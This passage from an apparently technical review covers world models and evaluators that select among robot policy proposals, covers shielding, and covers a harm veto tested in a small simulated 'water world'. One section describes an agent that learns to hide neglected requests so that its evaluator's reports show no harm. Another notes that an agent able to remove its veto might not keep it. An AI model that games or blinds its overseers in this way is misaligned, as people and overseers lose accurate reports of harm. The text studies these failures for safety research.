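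The last assumption allows for a model that gets some probabilities wrong but still ranks every policy correctly, in which case no such pair exists.

The proof compares the direction in which small changes to a policy improve its true value with the direction in which they improve its value in the model. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. Its true value rises by 1 for each unit of the first and doesn't depend on the second, while its value in the model rises by 1 for each unit of either. Raising the first number by one small unit and lowering the second by two raises the true value by one unit and lowers the value in the model by one, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. Such a change is impossible only if the two directions agree everywhere, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the model then ranks every policy correctly.

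The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies within a small margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't apply to a finite list of candidates, so 100 fixed proposals may or may not include a reversed pair. An earlier result shows that on nearly any finite list, some imperfect reward function avoids all reversals. The paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models.

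The theorem doesn't determine how large a reversal is, and many will be too small to matter. Rearranging the paper's safe-horizon formula shows that, over an effective horizon of H steps, no reversal exceeds about δH² in both reality and the model, where δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities. With δ at 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, this limit is 100 points, which is the maximum possible score, so it no longer guarantees anything.

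The theorem also doesn't show how often a planner will run into a reversal. Its proof doesn't cover continuous states, which the robots and mazes in this section have. Even if it did, it would apply equally to every imperfect model in Tian and colleagues' tests, yet their planners' adversarial rates ranged from 0% to 68%.

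## Choosing among a robot policy's own proposals

In the maze experiments with CriticJEPA, a world model that misled a gradient search could still help a robot choose among ready-made plans. Many robot systems similarly use a large trained policy to propose actions and a separate evaluator to pick one.

The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It is trained by imitating demonstrations. It produces a *chunk*, a short sequence of perhaps 16 or 32 actions, and because this process is partly random, the same input can lead to several different chunks.

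Selection is best-of-N sampling applied to movements. The frozen policy samples N chunks, the evaluator scores them, and the robot executes the first part of the highest-scoring chunk, then observes the scene and chooses again. Because the policy doesn't change, engineers can add an evaluator to a model they can't afford to retrain. All the results below come from simulators, except those under "On a physical robot".

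### V-GPS and RoboMonkey

Two early selectors learned from different signals. V-GPS (Nakamoto, Mees, Kumar and Levine, 2024) ranks actions by estimated long-run return, using a Q function trained by offline reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. RoboMonkey (Kwok and colleagues, 2025) ranks actions by how good they look now, using a vision-language model trained on synthetic preferences between pairs of actions. It also creates most of its own candidates by taking a few samples from the policy, fitting a bell-shaped distribution to them and drawing the rest from that distribution.

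In the preprint *Look Before You Leap*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran both selectors to compare them with their own method. On 12 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, V-GPS raised the success rate of π0.5, a widely used VLA, from 62.7% to 64.7%. On four tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator, RoboMonkey raised the success rate of the older π0 from 38.5% to 46.3%. The policies and tasks differ, so these figures don't show which selector is better.

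### What selection could gain at most

Choosing among chunks can change the outcome only if some lead to success and others to failure. *Headroom* is the best chunk's chance of success minus that of a randomly chosen one, and it is the most any evaluator can gain over random choice.

Xie and colleagues argue that current VLAs have a lot of room to improve because the policies already contain competent behaviour and mainly lack a way to recognise it. On a set of simulated tasks, a single attempt succeeded 33% of the time, but at least one of 32 attempts succeeded 92% of the time. However, each attempt was a complete episode with many random choices, so some of this gap may come from luck that no evaluator could predict. If every attempt had the same independent one-in-three chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, but an evaluator would gain nothing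 by choosing between them in advance.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, a September preprint, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured headroom at single decisions for Cosmos Policy, a *world action model*, which generates a chunk together with a prediction of the scene the chunk will produce. They saved 48 states from 12 episodes of four kitchen tasks. From each state they executed 16 sampled chunks separately, each time letting the same policy continue until the episode ended.

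In 42 of the 48 states, all 16 chunks led to the same result, so the choice made no difference. In the other six, an average of 17.7% of the chunks led to success. An oracle that always picked a successful chunk where one existed would raise the success rate from 68.9% under random choice to 79.2%, a gain of 6/48 × (1 − 0.177), or 10.3 percentage points.

The model's own value estimate recovered none of this gain. In the six mixed states, it scored a successful chunk above a failed one 54% of the time on average (AUC 0.54), compared with 50% for guessing. Its top choice failed in all six states, while a random choice would have succeeded in about one. Two other scores, one based on image similarity and one on a vision-language model's judgement of progress, ordered 40% of such pairs correctly. Six states from three episodes are too few to show that any of these scores is worse than guessing.

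Yuan and colleagues got similar results in a larger test, in which they executed every chunk in full from 64 states taken from all phases of an episode. Thirteen of the states were mixed, and the value estimate reached 51.6%, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for the oracle. They also used 17 different scores to choose among four chunks at every decision of complete episodes. With the best of these scores, the policy succeeded 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% without selection, a difference within the noise.

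### How much of the headroom was luck

Yuan and colleagues ran each candidate to the end only once. The policy makes many more random choices after the chunk, so a chunk can appear successful because later events happened to go well. Picking the successes afterwards can therefore overstate what an evaluator could achieve, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 16 chunks each have an independent 50% chance of success. The oracle almost always finds a success among them, so the apparent headroom is about 50 points, but the true headroom is zero.

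Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, an October preprint based on more than 100,000 simulated runs. They ran each candidate several times from the same saved state, with different random numbers after the chunk. They set aside one run, chose the candidate that did best across the others, scored it on the run set aside, and repeated this for every run. In the example with 16 equal chunks, this *held-out* estimate averages zero.

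They first reproduced the earlier result, with an oracle gain of 12.3 points on three kitchen tasks. On repeated runs, the single-run oracle gained 10.2 points on average, but the held-out estimate was only 0.9 points. About 98% of the variation between candidates changed when the later random numbers changed.

Three runs are too few to choose a candidate reliably, so the held-out figure tends to be too low. The true headroom lies between that figure and the average from choosing and scoring on the same runs, which is too high. To narrow the range, Gao and colleagues ran each candidate 17 times on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of manipulation tasks with altered starting conditions.

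| World action model | Headroom from single runs, in points | Range for true headroom, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 7.9 | 1.9–4.1 |
| Flex-π | 4.3 | 1.4–2.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 6.4 | 2.1–4.0 |

These results also suggest another explanation for the AUC of 0.54. If most of the difference between success and failure arises after the chunk, even a perfect evaluator of chunks would often score near chance.

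### Making the candidates differ

The headroom was small because the sampled chunks were nearly identical. On the kitchen tasks, the gripper's positions after 16 steps typically differed by 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres from chunk to chunk. Gao and colleagues therefore built candidates by shifting the movement commands in the policy's chunk forward, back, left, right, up or down, which moved the gripper by about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres.

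The best of these candidates beat the policy's original chunk by 4.5 to 16 points on most tasks, and most of this gain remained in the held-out test. At the largest shift, however, the average shifted chunk did 7 to 14 points worse than the original. Most changes to a trained policy's action are harmful, so an evaluator that can't distinguish good shifts from bad ones lowers the robot's success rate. When Cosmos Policy's value estimate was used to choose among the original and six shifted chunks, success fell by 9.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points lost by choosing at random.

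Nearly all the room for improvement was at decisions where the policy was about to fail. For Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus, 10.4 of the 11.2 points of possible improvement came from states in which the original chunk failed in all four runs. The best direction depended on the state, and no single correction helped in every state.

### Judging states and comparing actions

Cosmos Policy's value estimate was good at judging states but poor at ranking chunks. After extra training on the policy's own episodes, it separated states that led to success from states that led to failure with an AUC of about 0.90. But when it ranked the policy's samples for a single state, the ranking's correlation with the real outcomes was at most 0.05. The training objective mostly rewards recognising large differences between states, such as whether the robot has already dropped the bowl, rather than slight differences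 between chunks for the same state. Bakshi and Bose's reward models had the same weakness.

The model's predictions contained the missing information. Gao and colleagues trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations for the imagined future, to predict which candidate would succeed. Its average rank correlation with the outcomes of shifted chunks was 0.19, compared with 0.01 for the value estimate. The same kind of readout applied to the real future reached 0.15, so they found no sign that errors in the imagined images limited selection.

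Other frozen policies contain similar information. In the preprint *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a linear readout of π0.5's activations ordered about 92% of pairs correctly when both states came from the same task and time step. But the two states in each pair came from different episodes, so this still tests how well the readout judges states.

Zhang and colleagues then used the readout to choose among 16 chunks, which raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%. Their selector first tried each candidate in the true simulator for five steps. If any candidates completed the task, the selector chose among those. Otherwise, it added the simulator's reward to the readout's score. The gain can't be credited to the readout alone, and a physical robot could not use this method.

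### A gate on departures from the policy

Since departures help mainly where the policy is about to fail, Gao and colleagues used one evaluator to decide whether to depart and another to decide what to do instead. At steps 0, 32 and 64 of an episode, their selector does the following:

1. The world action model imagines the result of the policy's own chunk.
2. A gate, trained on recorded outcomes, estimates from the model's activations whether that chunk will end in failure.
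3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk unchanged.
4. Otherwise the model imagines twelve shifted versions of the chunk, a ranker scores them, and the robot executes the best.

This is a one-step gate that falls back on a ranked set of alternatives. An earlier design had no separate gate and switched from the original proposal only if another candidate outscored it by a set margin. In validation, the best setting was never to switch, although later exploratory tests with stronger regularisation found settings that gained up to 2 points.

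They tested single decisions in 400 new states to see what each part contributed. The gate triggered a departure from the policy's own chunk in 45% of the decisions, and in those cases the policy's chunk succeeded only 52% of the time.

| What the robot did when the gate predicted failure | Change in success per decision, in points |
|---|---|
| Random shift | −1.9 |
| The one shift that had worked best in training | +0.1 |
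| Shift chosen by the ranker | +2.0 |

The gate alone is therefore not enough. With the ranker, the gains came from replacing chunks that would have failed. In 42% of the departures, the policy's chunk failed in all eight runs, and its replacement succeeded 15% of the time. When the gate was wrong and the policy's chunk would have succeeded every time, departing lowered the success rate by 7.6 points. Ranking without the gate was also weak. In a separate validation test, departing at every decision gained 0.9 points, which is within the noise, while departing at about half of them gained 2.6.

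The imagined future may not be essential to the ranking. A ranker that used only the current state and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points on tasks it had seen in training, compared with 2.5 for the full version.

Gao and colleagues then ran complete episodes, three times each, with and without the selector.

| Episodes | Policy alone | With selector | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
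| Training tasks, all episodes | 76.9% | 81.6% | +4.7 |
| Training tasks, altered robot start | 65.1% | 75.8% | +10.7 |
| Training tasks, altered object layout | 88.6% | 87.4% | −1.3 |
| Unseen tasks | 62.6% | 69.8% | +7.2 |
| The same episodes, selector trained on all tasks | 62.6% | 76.0% | +13.4 |

The changes are calculated before rounding. The selector helped most where the policy was weak. Where the policy already succeeded nearly 90% of the time, the selector did not help and may have done slight harm. Of the 1,440 paired runs on training tasks, 127 succeeded only with the selector and 59 only without it.

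The gain of 7.2 points on unseen tasks isn't directly comparable with the 4.7 points on training tasks, because the unseen tasks were tested only with altered robot starts, where there is more to gain. On the same episodes, a selector trained on all the tasks gained 13.4 points, so slightly more than half of the benefit carried over to unseen tasks. The gain varied across the four groups of tasks, from 1.8 points to 12.4. "Unseen" refers only to the selector's training, since the policy was the same throughout.

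### A margin between imagined outcomes

A gate can also judge the replacement instead of the policy's action. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, a preprint from October, built such a gate for an agent that learns a world model, a critic (its value function) and an *actor*, a fast policy that normally chooses the actions. During training, a planner searches for something better by refining 256 eight-step sequences over four rounds. The following rule decides whether its plan may override the actor:

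1. The agent runs the actor's own sequence through the world model four times. The model's predictions are partly random, so the four scores differ. Their average is G_actor and their standard deviation is s.
2. It runs the winning plan through the model four more times, which gives the average G_plan.
3. It executes the plan's first action if G_plan − G_actor > 2s, and otherwise follows the actor.

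If the actor's sequence averages 10 with s = 1, a plan has to average more than 12 to be accepted. If s is only 0.2, an average of 10.5 is enough.

Like any fresh scores, the scores from these runs are free of the luck that helped the plan win the search, but they still include the errors that the world model makes every time. The value of s doesn't reveal those errors either, because it measures only how much the predictions vary.

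To check the gate against actual outcomes, Tran and Yu used saved versions of the agent to execute both the planned action and the actor's action from identical simulator states. Across 9,000 decisions, the planned action led to a better return 33% of the time. This rate was about 24% in the tenth of decisions with the smallest margins relative to s, and 42% in the tenth with the largest. A larger margin therefore makes improvement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The gate accepted 47% of the plans, while a rule that accepted any positive margin would have accepted 91%.

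They also let the planner act for 50 steps from each of 1,800 states.

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries, in 1,054 states where the actor fails | 25 | 44 |
| Lost successes, in 746 states where the actor succeeds | 31 | 13 |
| Net change in successes | −6 | +31 |

Without the gate, planning did slightly more harm than good. The gate also increased recoveries, which is more surprising because a stricter rule could miss some. This is possibly because an ungated planner can spoil a good intervention with a bad one a few steps later. Even with the gate, the net benefit was small, at 1.7% of the states.

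The gate affects only the data the agent collects in training. In the final evaluation, the actor works alone. On three tasks that require precise handling, actors trained with the gate succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 32% for actors trained with ungated planning. The gate helped on two tasks and made little difference on the third. These results show that gated planning can produce better training data, but they don't measure what the gate would add to a finished robot.

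### Uncertainty and priors in a distilled Q-model

Tree search is slow and needs a simulator, so Xie and colleagues search in advance and train a network to reproduce the results. Their method, SVA, uses a tree search much like the one in Go programs, with the frozen policy proposing the branches. The policy also plays each branch to the end or to a step limit, and the average return becomes the training target for the chunk at the start of the branch. A small vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters learns to predict these targets. At deployment, it scores each candidate a with

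score(a) = μ(a) − λ₁σ(a) + λ₂ log p(a).

As in Bakshi and Bose's cautious ensemble, μ is the average of five predictions of the return and σ is their standard deviation. Here the five predictions come from separate output layers of one network. The prior p is the share of the policy's samples that match the candidate, so unusual proposals score lower.

In one household task, the instruction mentions an apple on the sofa but asks the robot to move a plate. The policy proposed going to the sofa with a frequency of 0.4375 and fetching the plate with a frequency of 0.0625. The Q-model assigned these plans values of −0.13 and 0.29. These tasks used a prior weight of λ₂ = 0.1, which gives scores of −0.21 and 0.02 without the uncertainty term, so the robot fetches the plate. If λ₂ were above about 0.22, the prior would outweigh the Q-values and the robot would go to the sofa. A larger λ₂ protects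 against an evaluator that overrates unusual proposals, but it also preserves the policy's frequent mistakes.

It is unclear how much either term contributes. For the robot arms, the prior's weight was 0.001 or zero, so it had almost no influence. The five output layers learn from the same targets, so they may share errors, as the models in the cautious ensemble did. Xie and colleagues ablated other parts of the method. On a navigation benchmark, the full version succeeded 56.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% when the Q-model learned from ordinary episodes instead of tree search, 43.3% when a majority vote replaced the Q-model, and 39.2% with a single candidate.

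SVA outperformed the earlier selectors, reaching 67.8% on RoboTwin, compared with 64.7% for V-GPS, and 50.7% on SimplerEnv, compared with 46.3% for RoboMonkey. The SimplerEnv comparison gave SVA an advantage, because its evaluator had trained on searches in that environment while RoboMonkey's was used as released.

### On a physical robot

Xie and colleagues also tested SVA on a pair of robot arms at a table. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations from the real robot and adapted the Q-model to them, then froze both networks. The five tasks included pressing a bell, picking up two bottles and stacking two blocks.

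| Scene | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with SVA |
|---|---|---|
| Only the objects needed | 66 of 125 (52.8%) | 79 of 125 (63.2%) |
| With irrelevant objects added | 41 of 125 (32.8%) | 60 of 125 (48.0%) |

Overall, success rose from 42.8% to 55.6%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4.4 points if the trials were independent. Successes at pressing the bell rose from 12 to 24 out of 50, but successes at stacking blocks in the uncluttered scene stayed at 15 out of 25. The physical tests didn't include V-GPS or RoboMonkey. They also don't show how well an evaluator trained only in simulation would do, because the Q-model had been adapted to real recordings.

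### Safe actions that lead nowhere

An action can be harmless in itself and still leave the robot with no way to finish its task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, a preprint, call this a *safe dead end*. They derive how an ideal selector would take it into account. In the simplest case, where the immediate rewards and costs of the candidates are left out, each candidate's weight is

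π(a) × Z(a),

where π(a) is the policy's probability for the action and Z(a) is the probability that the same policy will then complete the task safely. Suppose that a robot has three moves, none of which causes a collision.

| Move | Policy's probability | Chance of safe completion afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Back | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

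A selector that uses only the policy's preference and immediate safety chooses to move forward into the dead end. The ideal selector chooses to move back, although the policy assigns that move the lowest probability.

Computing Z exactly would require working through all possible futures, so Nguyen and colleagues approximate it. Their selector, VICS-G, combines the policy's preference, the predicted safety of the next move and a rough estimate of the prospects after that move, without simulating any futures. To save time, a gate first determines whether the policy's action needs further evaluation. If the gate accepts the forward move, the selector never evaluates the alternatives, and the robot enters the dead end.

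In six simulated settings, VICS-G lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's own. The success rate matters because a robot can also lower its safety cost by stopping before it finishes the task. In one episode chosen as an illustration, the robot had to find an apple. The policy alone failed with a cost of 23. A selector that considered only immediate safety ended the episode early with a cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11.

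Z depends on the policy that acts afterwards. A value of zero means that this policy can't finish safely from there, though another one might. The training targets in SVA and in Gao and colleagues' selector have the same limitation, because the frozen policy played the episodes to the end. If engineers later replace the policy, the evaluator still scores actions by what the old one would have done next. This mismatch need not be serious. On a household benchmark, Xie and colleagues trained a Q-model on searches with a Qwen model as the policy. When they used it unchanged with GPT-4o and with a Gemma model, success rose by 11.9 points for each.

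## A veto against harm in a small, fully specified world

If a world has few enough states, a computer can calculate the true harm of every action, and a researcher can check every veto decision. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, a preprint from November, Balogh (2026) builds such a world and compares a veto with two softer rules. The veto is a form of shielding, an older technique for keeping reinforcement-learning agents safe.

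### Shielding

A *shield* is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions and permits all others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment before the agent starts to learn. One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

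The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must stay open for three seconds, which at full inflow adds 6 litres. A rule that checked only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level could rise to at most 99 in that time. The tank could then overflow during the remaining two seconds.

To find such limits, the computer treats safety as a game against the environment:

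1. It starts with all states that satisfy the safety rule.
2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. It repeats step 2 until no more states drop out.

The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any state that remains. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is one of these states. It can act as a veto, giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or as a one-step gate with a safe fallback, checking the agent's chosen action and replacing it if it is unsafe.

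In a driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The guarantee holds only if the simplified model allows for everything the real environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside, because someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

### The water world

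Balogh responds to a suggestion by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that AI systems should care about people as a mother cares about her child. In the preprint, a supervising network teaches an agent which actions are acceptable and then leaves. The agent lives among a few people who sometimes ask for water. When nobody is waiting, a request arrives with probability one half at each step, and the agent has two steps to serve it. The water may be poisoned. The agent can do one of four things at each step:

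- give water to one of the people,
- do its own task, for a reward r₀,
- do a faster version of the task for r₀ + 1, which uses up all the time left for a pending request,
- replace the water with clean water.

Giving clean water to the person who asked earns a reward of R = 3 as thanks.

A fixed table gives each action an immediate grade based on what happens to the people. The grade is 0 if anyone receives poisoned water, 0.2 if a request expires, and 1 if nobody comes to harm. The agent's own reward does not affect the grade. Harm is one minus the grade.

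### Scoring the future that an action leaves open

Suppose someone is waiting, the water is poisoned and two steps are left. If the agent does its own task, nobody is harmed at this step, so the immediate grade is 1. But this leads to a safe dead end like those that robots run into, because at the next step the agent can only poison someone or let the request expire.

The evaluator, which Balogh calls a measure of acceptability, therefore learns a target that includes the future:

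g*(s, a) = the smaller of (i) the immediate grade and (ii) the best grade that the agent can still guarantee afterwards.

Part (ii) assumes the worst possible next state and the agent's best choices from then on. In the example, the grades are:

| Action | Immediate grade | Best grade guaranteed afterwards | g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do own task | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do fast task | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Give the poisoned water | 0 | 1 | 0 |
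| Replace the water | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The veto permits every action that scores at least one half. If no action does, it permits only those with the highest score, so at least one action is always available. The agent takes the permitted action most valuable to itself. Here it has to replace the water first, and it still has time to serve the request. If only one step were left, no action would reach one half, and the agent would let the request expire instead of poisoning someone.

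The function g* describes the worst case rather than estimating the probability of harm, so a harmful next state lowers the score by the same amount whether it is likely or extremely rare. This works in a world with few possible accidents, but if almost any action could hurt someone, nearly every action would fail the threshold and the agent would mostly use the fallback.

### When a penalty is large enough

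A simpler design would subtract a fixed penalty c from the value of a harmful action. As in the earlier example with three candidates, a large enough value outweighs any fixed penalty. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between serving a request, worth R, and ignoring it, worth the agent's own reward r₀ minus c. The agent ignores the request whenever r₀ exceeds R + c. With R = 3, a penalty of 10 works until r₀ passes 13, and a penalty of 1,000 works until r₀ passes 1,003.

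A finite penalty is enough if the agent's values have known limits. Suppose that the value of every action lies between −M and M. In the hardest case, the best permitted action is worth −M and a forbidden one is worth M. The permitted action wins only if −M > M − c, which means that c must exceed 2M. For M = 5, the penalty must be more than 10:

| Penalty c | Permitted action | Forbidden action after the penalty | Choice |
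|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −5 | −4 | Forbidden |
| 10 | −5 | −5 | Tie |
| 11 | −5 | −6 | Permitted |

A penalty above 10 always leads to the same choice as the veto, because no forbidden action can rank first and the permitted actions keep their order.

The penalty M must be larger than the greatest possible difference in value between two whole futures. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1 per step can add up to anything from −20 to 20, so M must exceed 40. A learned value function may also return values outside the assumed range unless the designers clip its output.

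Large penalties can also interfere with learning. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent trained with large penalties never reached the maximum reward, while the shielded agent did. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts penalties for harms that designers are willing to trade against performance, but objects to using them for non-negotiable requirements.

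### How a large reward outbids a multiplicative gate

Another soft rule multiplies the value of a harmful action by a factor g between 0 and 1. Suppose a request has one step left, the water is clean, the agent's own reward is 1, and everything that follows is worth 31.2 after discounting. Serving the request is worth 3 + 31.2 = 34.2. Doing the task instead is worth 1 + 31.2 = 32.2, which falls to 16.1 when g is 0.5, so the agent serves the request.

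If ignoring the request also brings a one-off reward J, the harmful action wins once 0.5 × (J + 32.2) is more than 34.2, which happens when J is above about 36. With g at 0.01, J has to exceed 3,391, and with g at one millionth, about 34 million. A smaller factor raises this threshold but keeps it finite.

A steady rise in the agent's ordinary reward has less effect than a one-off reward, because an agent that serves a request gives up only one step of work and can still collect the higher reward at later steps. As r₀ grows, the value of the future approaches 15.3 times r₀, or about 14.5 times r₀ after discounting. For large r₀, ignoring the request is therefore better only if g × (1 + 14.5) exceeds 14.5, which requires g to be above 0.936. With g = 0.5, the agent would keep serving requests however large its ordinary reward became.

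Multiplication also fails when values are negative. If a permitted action is worth −4 and a harmful one −5, multiplying the harmful action's value by 0.2 raises it to −1, so the harmful action ranks higher.

Balogh gives an alternative to the veto that also prevents any reward, however large, from outweighing harm. It compresses the values of permitted actions into the range from 1 to 2 and those of forbidden actions into the range from 0 to 1, keeping the order within each group. Every permitted action then ranks above every forbidden one, and value matters only among the permitted actions. But if the rule must leave permitted values unchanged and values have no limits, only the veto works, because a forbidden action with any finite score could beat a permitted action with a low enough value.

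### Comparing immediate and future-aware scores

Balogh tested the learned veto in the water world and in a second world about speech. In the speech world, the agent has two steps to answer a request. It can draft an answer privately, speak it or replace it, and it causes harm if it says a particular word to someone. The tests started from every state with a pending request in groups of two, three and four people, which gave 72 starts in the water world and 90 in the speech world. The agent's own reward was 60, twenty times the reward for serving a request.

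| Rule | Episodes with avoidable harm, of 162 | Speech tasks completed without the harmful word, of 90 | Average return to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly computed, future-aware shield | 0 | 90 | 22.73 |
| Learned measure with veto | 0 | 90 | 22.73 |
| Shield that scores immediate harm only | 18 | 90 | 35.52 |
| No veto | 144 | 0 | 68.67 |

All 18 failures of the immediate-harm shield happened in the situation described above, in which the agent did its own task while the water was poisoned and two steps remained. Looking ahead made no difference in the speech world, where the agent could still replace a bad draft at the last step. With a veto, the agent earned about a third of what it earned without one.

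The learned veto ran with three separately initialised networks for 486 episodes in total, 216 in the water world and 270 in the speech world. The agent completed all 270 speech tasks without the harmful word. In 54 water episodes, the water was already poisoned with one step left, and the agent let the request expire, which was the least harmful choice. It caused no harm in the other 162 water episodes.

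These episodes exhaustively check two small worlds, so there is no sampling error. However, none of them lasts longer than two actions, and the networks had already learned the correct decision for every type of situation and action in both worlds. The results show that a network can store the shield's decisions and keep them through further training, but not whether it would make good decisions about unfamiliar types of situation.

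In an earlier test, which Balogh had registered in advance, the measure learned immediate grades. One of five agents kept causing avoidable lapses even with the veto, because its measure scored waiting with poisoned water as harmless. The test as a whole did not meet its criteria, two of which were badly designed. It also showed that a good measure alone is not enough. With the veto off, three of the five agents still poisoned people although their measure was correct, because habits from training remained in their policies.

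### What the guarantee requires

Balogh proves that, under several conditions, an agent with this veto never causes harm worse than the lowest level it could have guaranteed from its starting state. This holds whatever reward the agent receives and however its policy later changes.

The first is a correct successor model, meaning that the agent's model includes every state that could follow each action. The measure's targets come from this model. If the model wrongly predicted that waiting leaves time to replace the water and serve the request, waiting would get a score of 1.

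The description of each situation must also be complete. The measure receives only one of 27 *roles*, which specifies the time left, the quality of the water and how the action relates to the person waiting. Because roles contain no names or images, the same 27 scores apply to any number of people. Balogh checked groups of up to 128 people, covering 144,646 combinations of state and action, and found no harmful action that passed the veto by mistake.

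Errors in the learned scores must stay below 0.1. Errors below 0.3 would still keep acceptable actions above the threshold and harmful ones below it, but the veto also has to rank the actions when all of them are harmful. If an expired request scored 0.01 and poisoning scored 0.29, the veto would choose poisoning, even though both errors are below 0.3.

Finally, later training must not corrupt the scores. Suppose a source that labels everything harmless has weight f in the measure's training. The score for an expired request then moves from 0.2 towards 0.2(1 − f) + f, which is one half when f is 3/8. In simulations with f between 0.40 and 0.55, the veto began to let harmful actions through after 11 to 27 updates. The agent's rate of wrong choices rose above one in a thousand only 129 to 535 updates after that, when its policy had found the newly permitted action. A period without harm is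 therefore poor evidence that the veto still works.

Freezing the measure would prevent such corruption, but Balogh also tried freezing only the required permission decisions in a network whose hidden layer has to keep learning another task. After each proposed update to that layer, the procedure refits the weights that turn the layer's activations into decisions. It accepts the update only if the new weights stay within a limit and still produce every required decision with a safety margin. Otherwise, it tries a smaller update or makes none.

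The test deliberately trained the network to represent harmful and harmless speech more alike. In one run, the procedure accepted 48 of 120 updates, some of them shortened, and rejected the rest. Of the three networks trained without this protection, one permitted 18 harmful speech choices, another blocked every action in 126 of the 162 states tested, and the third blocked every action in 18.

The proof also assumes that the veto and the update procedure stay in place. Balogh has no general result on whether an agent that could remove them would keep them.

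### When the description omits a distinction

Two small changes to the water world break the guarantee. In the first, two people can ask for water at once, but the role description mentions only one. With clean water and two steps left, the measure scores the agent's own task 1, because a single request can wait. When two people are waiting, the correct score is 0.2, because the one remaining step is not enough to serve both.

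The second change limits the supply of water. If two doses are left, the agent can give one to someone who hasn't asked and still serve the person who has. If only one is left, the same mistake leaves nothing for the person who asked. The role description doesn't include the number of doses, so the measure scores both actions 1.

In a group of four, the old scores permit 96 harmful combinations of state and action in the first variant and 24 in the second. Retraining the 27 scores can't fix this, because some roles now need two different scores. Fixing it requires a more detailed description, which raises the number of roles to 31 or 32 in the first variant and 36 or 37 in the second. The measure's input doesn't reveal the problem, because the new situations look exactly like familiar roles.

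### From a finite proof to learned perception

The proof assumes a correct role. A robot would have to infer the role from camera images, and a language model from text. If a vision network mistakes poisoned water for clean water, the measure gives serving it a score of 1, as it should for clean water, and the veto permits the poisoning. The proof still helps locate the cause of an avoidable harm. If the measure and the veto meet its conditions, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in perception, the successor model or the role description. The proof provides no estimate of how often such errors occur.

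An agent may also be able to influence what its evaluator observes. Balogh added an action that hides a neglected request. A measure trained on reported outcomes learned to score hiding as harmless. In one variant, the agent caused 0.264 harmful events per step by the paper's discounted count, while the reports showed none. A measure based on the person's observed state counted a request that vanished without relief as expired, and harm stayed at the unavoidable level of about 0.012. This protection would fail if the agent could fake the relief.

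*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that allows for errors in perception. The perception network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In the water world, an unclear image might yield both "clean" and "poisoned", and the agent would then have to replace the water before serving it. The chosen probability is valid only if the calibration data are representative of what the agent sees in operation, and the agent's own actions can change what it sees. There may also be no action that is safe in every state in the set.

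Small risks also add up. Scarbro and colleagues prove that a shield tolerating a risk of λ at each action limits the total risk over n steps to 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, if perception is perfect, the agent starts in a safe state, and it never runs out of permitted actions. If λ is 1%, the limit is 63% after 100 steps.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead estimates a range for each error rate of the perception network. Its shield tracks every belief about the true state consistent with these ranges and permits an action only if it is safe with sufficient probability under every one of those beliefs. If the probability that the water is clean could be from 0.85 to 0.95 and the requirement is 0.9, the agent may not serve it. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the real error rates stay within the estimated ranges, an assumption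 that a change of lighting or camera could invalidate. The version with the guarantee was also too slow for the largest systems tested.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but relaxes the requirement for a correct successor model. It estimates ranges for the transition probabilities from sampled data and builds a shield that is safe for the worst case within those ranges. With high confidence, the shield keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit, and it becomes less restrictive as the data increase. In the paper's experiments, a shield built on single best estimates of the probabilities could violate the limit.

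These methods handle uncertainty about states and outcomes the designers have listed. If the description cannot represent a second person waiting, a wider range for the probability that the water is clean would not reveal that person.

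## Safety filters for robots that act on imagined futures

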